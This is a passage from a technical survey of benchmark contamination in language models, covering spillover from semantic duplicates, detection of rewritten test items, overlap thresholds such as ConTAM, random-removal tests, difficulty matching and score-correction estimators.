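Only MBPP had a suitable control benchmark, HumanEval, which also consists of short programming exercises. After Olmo 3 trained on semantic duplicates of MBPP, its HumanEval accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The duplicates included new solutions with a comment explaining every line, which may have made them useful as general training data.

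Olmo 3 had also been exposed to some of the benchmarks before the experiment began. Its reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, an error its developers have since fixed, and its corpus had semantic duplicates of every MBPP item. Many "unseen" items were therefore already exposed. MuSR is the cleanest of the three benchmarks because the search found no duplicates of it.

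### Replacing 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning samples

Fine-tuning only on test items is an extreme form of contamination. For a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues first estimated how common semantic duplicates are. About 40% of the 0.1% of training samples that most closely matched an MBPP item were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training samples.

They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary samples. In the contaminated version, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of the 125 items in the seen half. In another version, they replaced 500 with exact copies. Every model trained on the same number of samples for ten passes and answered every question 20 times.

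The table gives the difference from the clean model after ten passes, in percentage points. The last column is the share of the effect on seen items that a seen-minus-unseen comparison would miss, even after subtracting the clean model's gap between the halves.

| Model and replacement samples | Seen half | Unseen half | Seen minus unseen | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, semantic duplicates | +16.9 | +11.4 | 5.5 | 67% |
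| Qwen3-8B, semantic duplicates | +13.2 | +9.9 | 3.3 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, semantic duplicates | +15.3 | +11.4 | 3.9 | 75% |
| Olmo-3-7B, exact copies | +23.0 | +0.2 | 22.8 | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, exact copies | +38.8 | +6.6 | 32.2 | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, exact copies | +37.7 | +11.7 | 26.0 | 31% |

Using the unseen items as the control group would have hidden between two thirds and three quarters of the effect of training on semantic duplicates, but less than a third of the effect of training on exact copies. After training on exact copies, Olmo scored 75.5% on the mysteries it had seen and 51.2% on the others, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects, so it had memorised answers without learning to solve mysteries. Semantic duplicates, which were four different stories about the same facts, are harder to memorise, so the model may have learned a method that also worked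 on the unseen half. However, the difference between semantic duplicates and exact copies on Olmo's unseen items was not significant (*p* = 0.084).

The 11.4-point spillover in Olmo also looks inflated. After five passes, the clean model scored 57.4% on the unseen half and the contaminated one scored 56.5%, so there was no spillover. By ten passes, the contaminated model had risen to 62.4% and the clean one had fallen to 51.0%, close to chance. If the clean model had stayed at 57.4%, the difference would have been 5.0 points. A developer would probably have stopped training a model that was getting worse.

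The results for the two Qwen models are more convincing, because their clean versions improved between five and ten passes and still scored well below the contaminated ones on the unseen half. The significance tests compare results item by item, so they don't account for chance differences between training runs. The Qwen models' pre-training data is not public, but any earlier exposure would have affected the clean and contaminated versions alike.

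The rate of 4 in 10,000 may be too high for many benchmarks. MBPP consists of exercises that many beginners practise, and the same search found only a few duplicates for a typical CodeForces problem and none for MuSR. Each model was also trained on every duplicate ten times, and the duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning data.

The clean models were not trained on any murder mysteries, so these effects reflect both practice on this type of problem and exposure to particular items. A fourth version trained on 500 newly written mysteries would have separated the two. Without it, the seen-minus-unseen column is the best estimate of the effect of exposure to particular items.

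### When training on an item does not help its relatives

Spillover does not always occur. Exact copies of MBPP items raised accuracy by 16.6 points on those items and by 2.4 points on the unseen half. The 2.4-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points if the two scores are independent. The unseen half would have been a reasonable control in that case. The 7.2-point spillover from semantic duplicates of MBPP items is also within about 1.5 standard errors of zero.

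Exposure mostly did not improve results on Hubble's held-out items, apart from the near-identical ones in ELLie. Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of test items in a pre-training corpus is enough for a model to memorise them but not to learn the task. Hubble's planted text was also a tiny share of its training data, compared with 5% of the samples in the MuSR experiment.

Spillover can also be negative. When Wei and colleagues planted one sentence from a WinoGrande pair, the contaminated models scored lower on its partner. In an invented example, the answer to "The jug didn't fit on the shelf because the ___ was too tall" is "jug", but if the sentence ends in "too low", the answer is "shelf". The models seem to have remembered the answer to one sentence and given it for the other.

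A memorised answer still helps when the item is paraphrased. Suppose a model would solve 70% of items without exposure. After training on them, it repeats a memorised answer on a random 20% of items, even when the wording changes slightly, and solves the rest at the same 70% rate.

| Version | Memorised answer | Accuracy (%) | Original minus this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | 0.8 × 70 + 20 = 76 | – |
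| Paraphrase | Correct | 0.8 × 70 + 20 = 76 | 0 |
| Changed answer | Wrong | 0.8 × 70 + 0 = 56 | 20 |

The true exposure effect is 76 − 70 = 6 points. Comparison with the paraphrase shows none of it, while comparison with the changed-answer version gives more than three times the true figure, because the model also fails items that it could have solved before the leak. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem can inflate the estimate in the same way. If the model has learned a better method instead of an answer, it will do better on all three versions, and neither comparison will show the gain.

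Changing the format can also stop a memorised answer from helping. Wei and colleagues planted some WinoGrande items as complete sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the multiple-choice items as sentence completions, accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose. A test in only one format could therefore miss a leak or even suggest that the leak hurt performance.

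Training on paraphrases did not always help Hubble models. Wei and colleagues trained two additional models, with one and eight billion parameters, in which they replaced each planted copy of an MMLU question with a paraphrase, using the instructions from Yang, Chiang and colleagues. Both models scored at chance on the original questions. The same two models also trained on paraphrased biographies of invented people, and they did learn facts from those. The larger model picked out a missing detail 89% of the time when given the rest of a biography, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When given only a person's name, the larger paraphrase-trained model did better than the one trained on exact copies.

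The MMLU result conflicts with the fine-tuning studies, in which training on reworded items raised scores on the originals. The stage of training may explain part of the difference. The form of the answers may also matter, since an MMLU answer is only an option letter, while a biography states its facts in full.

Some models also answer paraphrases inconsistently for reasons unrelated to contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail a question in its original wording but answer a paraphrase correctly, as well as the reverse. A correct answer to the original wording and a wrong answer to a paraphrase are therefore only weak evidence that a model memorised the item.

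### Detecting variant contamination

If reworded items in the training data can raise scores, evaluators need to know which test items are affected before they use the others as a control. In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the presence of such items variant contamination. Their definition includes problems with new names, settings or numbers, as long as the reasoning stays the same. When the numbers change, the answer usually does too, so a model can benefit only by learning the method.

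To test detection methods, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite items from Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the rewrites. The models' accuracy on the original benchmarks rose even though no original item was in the training data.

Their detector has the model answer a question 50 times. For each answer, it adds up the log-probabilities of the 20 least likely tokens and divides by the answer's length. It then calculates the variance of this number over the 50 answers and flags the question if the variance is high. The idea is that a contaminated model sometimes recalls a memorised solution and sometimes works without one, which makes its answers more varied. If it recalls the solution in a share *p* of attempts, and the two kinds of answer average μ₁ and μ₂ on this measure, the variance is:

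variance = average variance within each kind + *p*(1 − *p*)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

The last term is largest when the model recalls the solution half the time. It disappears when *p* reaches 1, so by this formula the detector could miss an item that the model recalls on every attempt.

Liang and colleagues report how often a detector ranks a contaminated item above a clean one; random guessing would score 0.5. Their detector scored between 0.67 and 0.77. An older method based on edit distance scored between 0.49 and 0.60. Another older method, based on the least likely tokens, reached 0.69 on Omni-MATH but fell below 0.5 on SuperGPQA.

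A score of 0.75 means that the detector ranks one pair in four the wrong way round, so it can't guarantee that a control group is free of rewritten test items. It also doesn't measure how much contamination raised scores on the affected items. GPT-4o wrote all the variants and the models were fine-tuned on them, so the detector may perform differently on web variants in pre-training data.

### Does spillover count as inflation?

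Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for gains on unseen items that don't extend to related benchmarks, and they regard it as a form of inflation. They argue that people read a score on a reasoning benchmark as evidence of general reasoning ability, so the score is misleading if the model has only learned to solve MuSR's mysteries, even when it is tested on mysteries it has never seen.

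In their study of score correction, Wei and colleagues assume, by contrast, that spillover is part of generalisation and needs no correction. Their simulation has no spillover because they use the clean model's answers for all unexposed items. With a real contaminated model, however, a method that treats the model's answers to unexposed items as uncontaminated would leave the spillover in the corrected score.

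Whether spillover counts as inflation can matter more than any other choice in the analysis. After exposure to semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 76.2% on the whole benchmark, compared with 62.8% for its clean version. If spillover counts as inflation, the score is about 13.4 points too high. If it doesn't, only the extra 3.9 points on the seen half count, and the overall score is about 2.0 points too high.

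The right figure depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a model to solve more problems of exactly this type should use its accuracy on unseen items, 74.7%, without subtracting the spillover. This smaller correction also suits measuring what the leaked items added beyond ordinary practice on similar problems. Someone comparing two models' general reasoning needs the larger correction, provided that the extra skill is confined to the benchmark.

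Testing is needed to tell whether the skill is confined to the benchmark, and there is little evidence so far. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. HumanEval met that condition for MBPP, and the HumanEval score rose, so the MBPP gain looks more like real improvement in programming than shallow generalisation. No equally good test exists yet for MuSR.

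Spiesberger and colleagues also discuss a more basic objection, that developers may aim to include every common task in the training data, and that if a model works well in practice, it may not matter how far its skills extend beyond that data. They accept this goal as legitimate but argue that developers who pursue it should say that their test items resemble the training data. They also doubt that a model that fills the gaps between known examples, however well, is equivalent to one that can handle new kinds of problems.

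This disagreement concerns items that the model has not seen in any form. Gains on paraphrases of leaked items are harder to defend as generalisation. In LeakScale, the adapters did better on paraphrases only because they had been exposed to the answers, and they were still guessing on unexposed tasks. Even an evaluator who treats spillover to unseen items as real ability should count the gain on paraphrases as inflation.

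## Building comparison groups when the model cannot be retrained

Most evaluators have one finished model and cannot train another for comparison. If they can search its training corpus, they can label each test item by whether its text overlaps with the corpus, then compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. But items do not leak at random, so the groups may differ in difficulty, subject or length as well as in exposure. The labels also contain errors, because a text search misses paraphrases and flags items that only share common phrases with the corpus. "Flagged" and "unflagged" are therefore safer names for the groups than "exposed" and "unexposed".

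### Scores with and without the flagged items

Developers usually report how far the score falls when they leave out the flagged items. Singh and colleagues call this the estimated performance gain:

estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on unflagged items

If the search flags a share *f* of the items, the estimated gain equals *f* × (accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on unflagged items). With 20% of items flagged, 80% accuracy on those and 70% on the rest, the overall score is 72% and the estimated gain is 2 points.

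In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a one-billion-parameter model's scores on benchmark items with different amounts of overlap with its training data. When they looked for matches of 13 tokens, they found a significant difference only on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The model scored 81.1 on DROP items with little or no overlap, 82.3 on all items, and 85.5 on items with at least 80% of their tokens in a match. Contamination therefore raised the overall DROP score by an estimated 1.2 points. When they looked for matches of 20 tokens instead, the difference on DROP was no longer significant.

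Their rule for significance requires four groups to differ from the average: items with less than 20% overlap, at least 20%, less than 80%, and at least 80%. These groups form two complementary pairs, so the rule is less strict than four independent tests would be. If the items below 20% score worse than average, the rest must score better.

The published figures also imply a score of about 78 on the 672 items with between 20% and 80% overlap, which is lower than the score on items with hardly any overlap. Chance could explain the difference. But if the groups differed only in exposure, the model should score at least as high on partly overlapping items as on clean ones, so the groups may also differ in difficulty.

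### How ConTAM chooses an overlap measure

Every overlap search needs a minimum match length and a threshold for how much of an item must match. Singh and colleagues developed ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method) to choose these settings based on how they relate to the model's scores. They assume that a useful measure flags items on which the model has an advantage, so they prefer settings that give a large estimated gain.

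A large gain based on a handful of remaining items could be noise, so ConTAM divides it by a standard error:

*z* = estimated gain / (σ/√*N*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results on the full benchmark, and *N* is the number of unflagged items. Suppose a model scores 60% on 1,000 items, which makes σ about 49 points. If a threshold flags 300 items and gives a gain of 4 points, *z* is 2.2. If another flags 600 items and gives the same gain, *z* is 1.6, so ConTAM selects the threshold that flags fewer items.

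Singh and colleagues compared four overlap measures on 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. Three of the measures add up all the matching passages in an item, wherever they appear in the corpus. The fourth counts only the longest match, so several stock phrases from unrelated documents can't add up to a high score. With this measure, they found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the others.

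Short matches worked better than long ones. On PIQA, 67.9% of items shared at least eight consecutive tokens with the Llama corpus, but only 33.8% shared ten. The items the longer match missed also contributed to the estimated gain. Ignoring passages that occurred only once in the corpus had a similar effect. Singh and colleagues conclude that earlier developers underestimated contamination because their rules flagged the wrong items. Singh and colleagues estimate that contamination raised the largest Llama 1 model's scores by 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

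These figures are hard to interpret as exposure effects, because ConTAM uses the difference in scores to decide which items to flag. A rule that flagged easy items would also produce a large gain. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend comparing only measures that are likely to capture contamination. They add that a rule that only flags easy items is unlikely to do so on every benchmark.

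On HellaSwag, the model picks the ending it assigns the highest probability, so a familiar phrase in the right ending may help even if it comes from an unrelated document. The measures that add up all matches showed more significant gains on this benchmark than the longest-match measure did, but some of those gains may not come from leaked items.

Singh and colleagues describe their analyses as "fundamentally correlational". To test whether the flagged text caused the higher scores, they suggest removing it from the corpus and retraining. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* had already tried this on a small scale, filtering out documents that made up from about 3% to more than 20% of the training tokens. The results led the researchers to doubt that documents flagged by matching word sequences are always contaminated.

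### When the leaked items are harder than the rest

A leak can have a large effect even when the estimated gain is small. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, and estimated almost no gain. Because about half the items were flagged, an estimate near zero means that the models did about equally well on flagged and unflagged questions. As with IronLLM, the flagged questions may have been harder, which could have hidden a real effect.

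An invented benchmark shows how large the error can be. It has 1,000 items, of which 300 leaked. The leaked items are hard, and a clean model would solve 30% of them. It would solve 70% of the other 700, so its score on the whole benchmark would be:

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 58%

Suppose the search flags exactly the 300 leaked items and there is no spillover. Leaving them out gives a score of 70%, which is 12 points too high because the remaining items are easier. The table shows what an evaluator would find for different levels of accuracy on the leaked items.

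| Accuracy on leaked items after exposure (%) | Reported score (%) | Score without leaked items (%) | Estimated gain (points) | True inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58 | 70 | −12 | 0 |
| 60 | 67 | 70 | −3 | 9 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 12 |
| 90 | 76 | 70 | 6 | 18 |

The estimated gain is always 12 points too low. Whenever there is no spillover, its error equals the share of leaked items times the difference in clean accuracy between the leaked items and the rest, which here is 0.3 × (30 − 70) = −12. Leaving out the leaked items makes the score in the second row less accurate, since the reported 67% was only 9 points too high.

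Singh and colleagues' summary of earlier model releases includes negative estimated gains, down to −9.8 points for GPT-3. Leaked answers are unlikely to make a model that much worse, so at least some of these estimates are probably negative because the flagged items were harder or the groups were small. If the flagged items are easier than the rest, a leak that had no effect will appear to have inflated the score.

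### Comparing with random removals

Leaving out any group of items changes a score a little by chance. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, a 2025 study of models that answer spoken questions, measured this variation. The researchers had added two synthetic collections, Krist (made from knowledge-rich web pages) and Quest (questions with answers), to their training data and wanted to know whether leaked test items explained the improvement.

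One study flagged any test item that shared a run of 6 to 13 tokens with synthetic text, removed the flagged items and recalculated the score. For comparison, it also removed the same number of items at random, 100 times. The *p*-value was the share of these random removals that gave a score at least as low as the one without the flagged items.

Removing benchmark items that match the training data changes which items are scored but leaves the training data intact. Unlike the retraining experiment in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, this method can't show how a model would do after training without the matching samples.

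Across four models and three benchmarks, one of the 12 tests was significant at the study's 1% level. That test used Spoken-LLaMA-Questions, which has 300 items, 23 of them flagged. The table shows the four models' results on that benchmark. The number of flagged items each model answered correctly can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Synthetic data in training | All 300 items (%) | Without flagged items (%) | Average random removal (%) | Flagged items correct | *p* |
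|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krist | 52.0 | 50.5 | 52.2 | 16 of 23 | 0.10 |
| Quest | 66.3 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 14 of 23 | 0.82 |
| Krist and a little Quest | 50.3 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 18 of 23 | below 0.01 |
| Krist and more Quest | 49.3 | 47.3 | 49.4 | 17 of 23 | 0.02 |

Random removal accounts for the size of the reduced test set better than ConTAM's standard error does. ConTAM treats the 277 remaining items as a new sample, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points at 50% accuracy. But the full test set of 300 items includes those same 277, so removing 23 items at random typically changes the score by only about 0.8 points. A drop of 2.3 points is therefore unusual in the third row, although ConTAM's *z* would be below 1.

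With only 100 removals, the test can't distinguish a *p*-value of 0.009 from one of 0.0001. An exact calculation gives a chance of about 0.44% that 23 random items include at least 18 that the model answered correctly, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.42% for 12 tests at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that contamination was not a major cause of the improvement, since adding synthetic data had raised scores on this benchmark by 3.7 to 19 points.

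Random removal does not control for difficulty. If the 23 flagged questions were easy but not contaminated, removing them would lower the score just as removing contaminated questions would. In the invented benchmark, where accuracy is 70% on both groups, the test would detect no contamination despite 12 points of inflation.

The Quest model provides a rough check on the difficulty of the 23 flagged items, because 18 of them had no match in its synthetic data. It solved 61% of the flagged items and 67% of the rest, so the flagged items were not easier for it. The three models trained on Krist solved 70% to 78% of the flagged items and only about half of the others. This suggests that exposure raised their scores on the flagged items, but 23 items are too few to be sure, and the models also differ in ability.

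Some flags were clearly wrong. One linked a question about the German government to an article about an American pilot because both contained the phrase "in the 1920s and early 1930s". The search also covered only the text behind the synthetic data, not the web audio that all four models were trained on. The researchers acknowledge that retraining would give better causal evidence, but they considered it too expensive.

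### Matching items with a panel of reference models

If the flagged items are harder, an evaluator can look for unflagged items that are equally hard. *Excess Separability* proposes rating each item's difficulty by the share of reference models that solve it. These models must predate the benchmark or have verified clean training data. The evaluator then resamples the groups until their ratings have the same distribution, and compares the scores again. ConStat also uses reference models, but it compares scores on whole benchmarks rather than individual items.

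To illustrate how matching could work on the invented benchmark, suppose the tested model, if clean, would solve 90% of the items the panel finds easy and 10% of those it finds hard.

| Panel's rating | Leaked items | Other items | Accuracy on other items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 | 525 | 90 |
| Hard | 225 | 175 | 10 |

Three quarters of the leaked items are hard, so the evaluator gives the unflagged hard items a weight of three quarters. The estimated clean accuracy on the leaked items is then 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 30%, and the estimate for the whole benchmark is the correct 58%. This requires some unflagged hard items, because otherwise there would be nothing to match the leaked hard items with.

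The panel may itself have trained on the leaked items. *Excess Separability* lists this as a limitation, since the method assumes that the panel is uncontaminated. If the panel had memorised 100 of the 225 hard leaked items and therefore rated them as easy, the matched estimate of clean accuracy on the leaked items would be 57% instead of 30%. The corrected benchmark score would then be 66%, 8 points too high.

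Regression to the mean causes a different error. When people select items for extreme values on a noisy measure, some of those items are there by luck, and a second measurement will usually be less extreme. The paper ranks items by how strongly a classifier identifies them as familiar from the model's internal activity, rather than by text overlap, and then compares accuracy in the top and bottom quarters. It warns that measuring accuracy on the same items used to fit the classifier can show a false gain, even in a clean model, so it requires separate items for measuring accuracy.

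Regression to the mean also affects matching when the panel is small. Suppose each of five panel models independently solves an easy item 70% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time. Among items that three of the five models solve, only 44% are easy in the leaked group, where three quarters of all items are hard, compared with 88% in the other group. With the accuracies in the table, a clean model would solve 45% of these leaked items and 80% of the items matched to them. A larger panel would reduce this error.

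Difficulty matching is still only a proposal, and *Excess Separability* reports no difficulty-matched scores. The familiarity ranking it depends on is also uncertain. The paper tested its classifier on models that had trained on PIQA items 7 or 50 times and found no reliable sign of exposure. One result had a *p*-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once the analysis included uncertainty in the baseline.

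### Inserting some test items before training

Developers who plan ahead can avoid relying entirely on accidental leaks. In work on score correction, Wei and colleagues propose what they call spiking, in which developers deliberately add some test items to the training data at known duplication counts and hold out others. The developer trains only one model, then uses the items with known exposure to learn how memorisation shows up in it. The developer can then estimate exposure for the remaining test items, which may have leaked by accident.

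The method uses two predictions for each item *i*:

- *m*ᵢ, the probability that the item was in the training data
- *c*ᵢ, the probability that a clean model would answer it correctly

To estimate *m*ᵢ, Wei and colleagues first score how predictable the item's text is to the model. One such score, Min-K%++, averages the log probabilities of the least likely tokens after adjusting for the model's uncertainty at each position. They then convert the score into a probability with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. To estimate *c*ᵢ, they apply the same scaling to another language model's confidence in the right answer, using only items known to be clean.

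If *y*ᵢ is 1 when the tested model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, the four estimators of the clean score are:

- naive: Σ*y*ᵢ / *n*
- weighting: Σ(1 − *m*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ / Σ(1 − *m*ᵢ)
- imputation: Σ*c*ᵢ / *n*
- combined: Σ[*m*ᵢ*c*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ] / *n*

The naive estimator leaves the score as it is. Weighting reduces the influence of items the model has probably seen, and excludes them when the predictions of exposure are certain. Imputation replaces all the model's answers with predicted clean results. The combined estimator keeps the answers to items that are probably clean and replaces the rest with predictions.

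In the invented benchmark with 90% accuracy on the leaked items, perfect predictions give 76% for the naive estimator, 70% for weighting, and the correct 58% for both imputation and the combined estimator. Real predictions are less certain. Suppose *m*ᵢ is 0.8 for leaked items and 0.1 for the rest, while *c*ᵢ averages 0.40 for leaked items (the correct value is 0.30) and 0.65 for the rest (the correct value is 0.70). Weighting then gives 71.7%, imputation 57.5% and the combined estimator 63.7%. Imputation comes closest partly because its errors on the two groups nearly cancel.

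Wei and colleagues set aside half of the planted and held-out items for calibration, then tested the estimators on their simulated Hubble test sets. The table gives the typical error on MMLU in percentage points, with the uncorrected errors in the first row. In the last three columns, the exposed items had 64 or 256 copies and were all easy, all medium or all hard.

| Estimator | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items exposed | Medium items exposed | Hard items exposed |
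|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

The combined estimator was the most accurate both when randomly chosen items had at least 16 copies and when the exposed items were of medium difficulty. With one copy, no correction was clearly better than the naive estimator, which leaves the score alone. The naive estimator was the most accurate when the exposed items were easy, and imputation was the most accurate when they were hard, although imputation's error of 10.5 points is still too large for most comparisons between models.

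The ranking of the estimators varies between benchmarks. On PopQA with 64 or 256 copies, imputation had an error of 1.4 points and the combined estimator had an error of 9.1. A developer would not know in advance how difficult the leaked items are, so choosing the best estimator for a real leak could be hard.

The experiment is also a rare test of ConTAM's selection rule against a known answer. Wei and colleagues applied the rule to Min-K%++ scores instead of text overlap, and it typically flagged about 60% of items when only 30% were exposed. When the exposed items were chosen at random, with 16 copies of each, the rule increased the typical error from 3.0 to 7.7 points on PIQA and from 5.1 to 7.8 on HellaSwag. It helped when the exposed items were hard, reducing the error on HellaSwag from 16.7 points to 5.2, perhaps because removing too many items partly offset the selection bias.

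About 10 planted and held-out items were enough to calibrate the simple memorisation predictor used for weighting. The predictor's curve has only two parameters, and the items covered a range of duplication counts. A fresh test of 10 clean items would be far less informative, with a standard error of about 16 points at 50% accuracy. The predictions of correctness needed several hundred items before imputation matched weighting.

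Developers may not need to plant items from every benchmark. At 64 or 256 copies, a memorisation predictor calibrated on Wikipedia passages reduced the error on MMLU from 13.1 to 5.5 points, nearly as much as one calibrated on MMLU itself. But when contamination was light, at one copy, it increased the error from 1.8 to 3.6 points on MMLU and from 0.9 to 5.7 on HellaSwag.

Single copies remain hard to detect, as in the original Hubble study. Min-K%++ ranked an MMLU item with one copy above a clean one only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for 16 copies. Wei and colleagues point out that light contamination also inflates scores less. But only 30% of the items in their test sets were exposed, and a single copy of an entire benchmark could inflate scores more. Weighting would help little in that case because it needs some clean items.

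Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies, so they do not know how well the method would correct for paraphrases and other semantic duplicates. The method also needs the developer's cooperation before training, because nobody can add planted items to a finished model's training data. Outside auditors could make the correction themselves if the developer published the planted items and their duplication counts. The developers of Apertus, an open language model, have already inserted marked texts to study memorisation. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that other developers may be willing to do the same.
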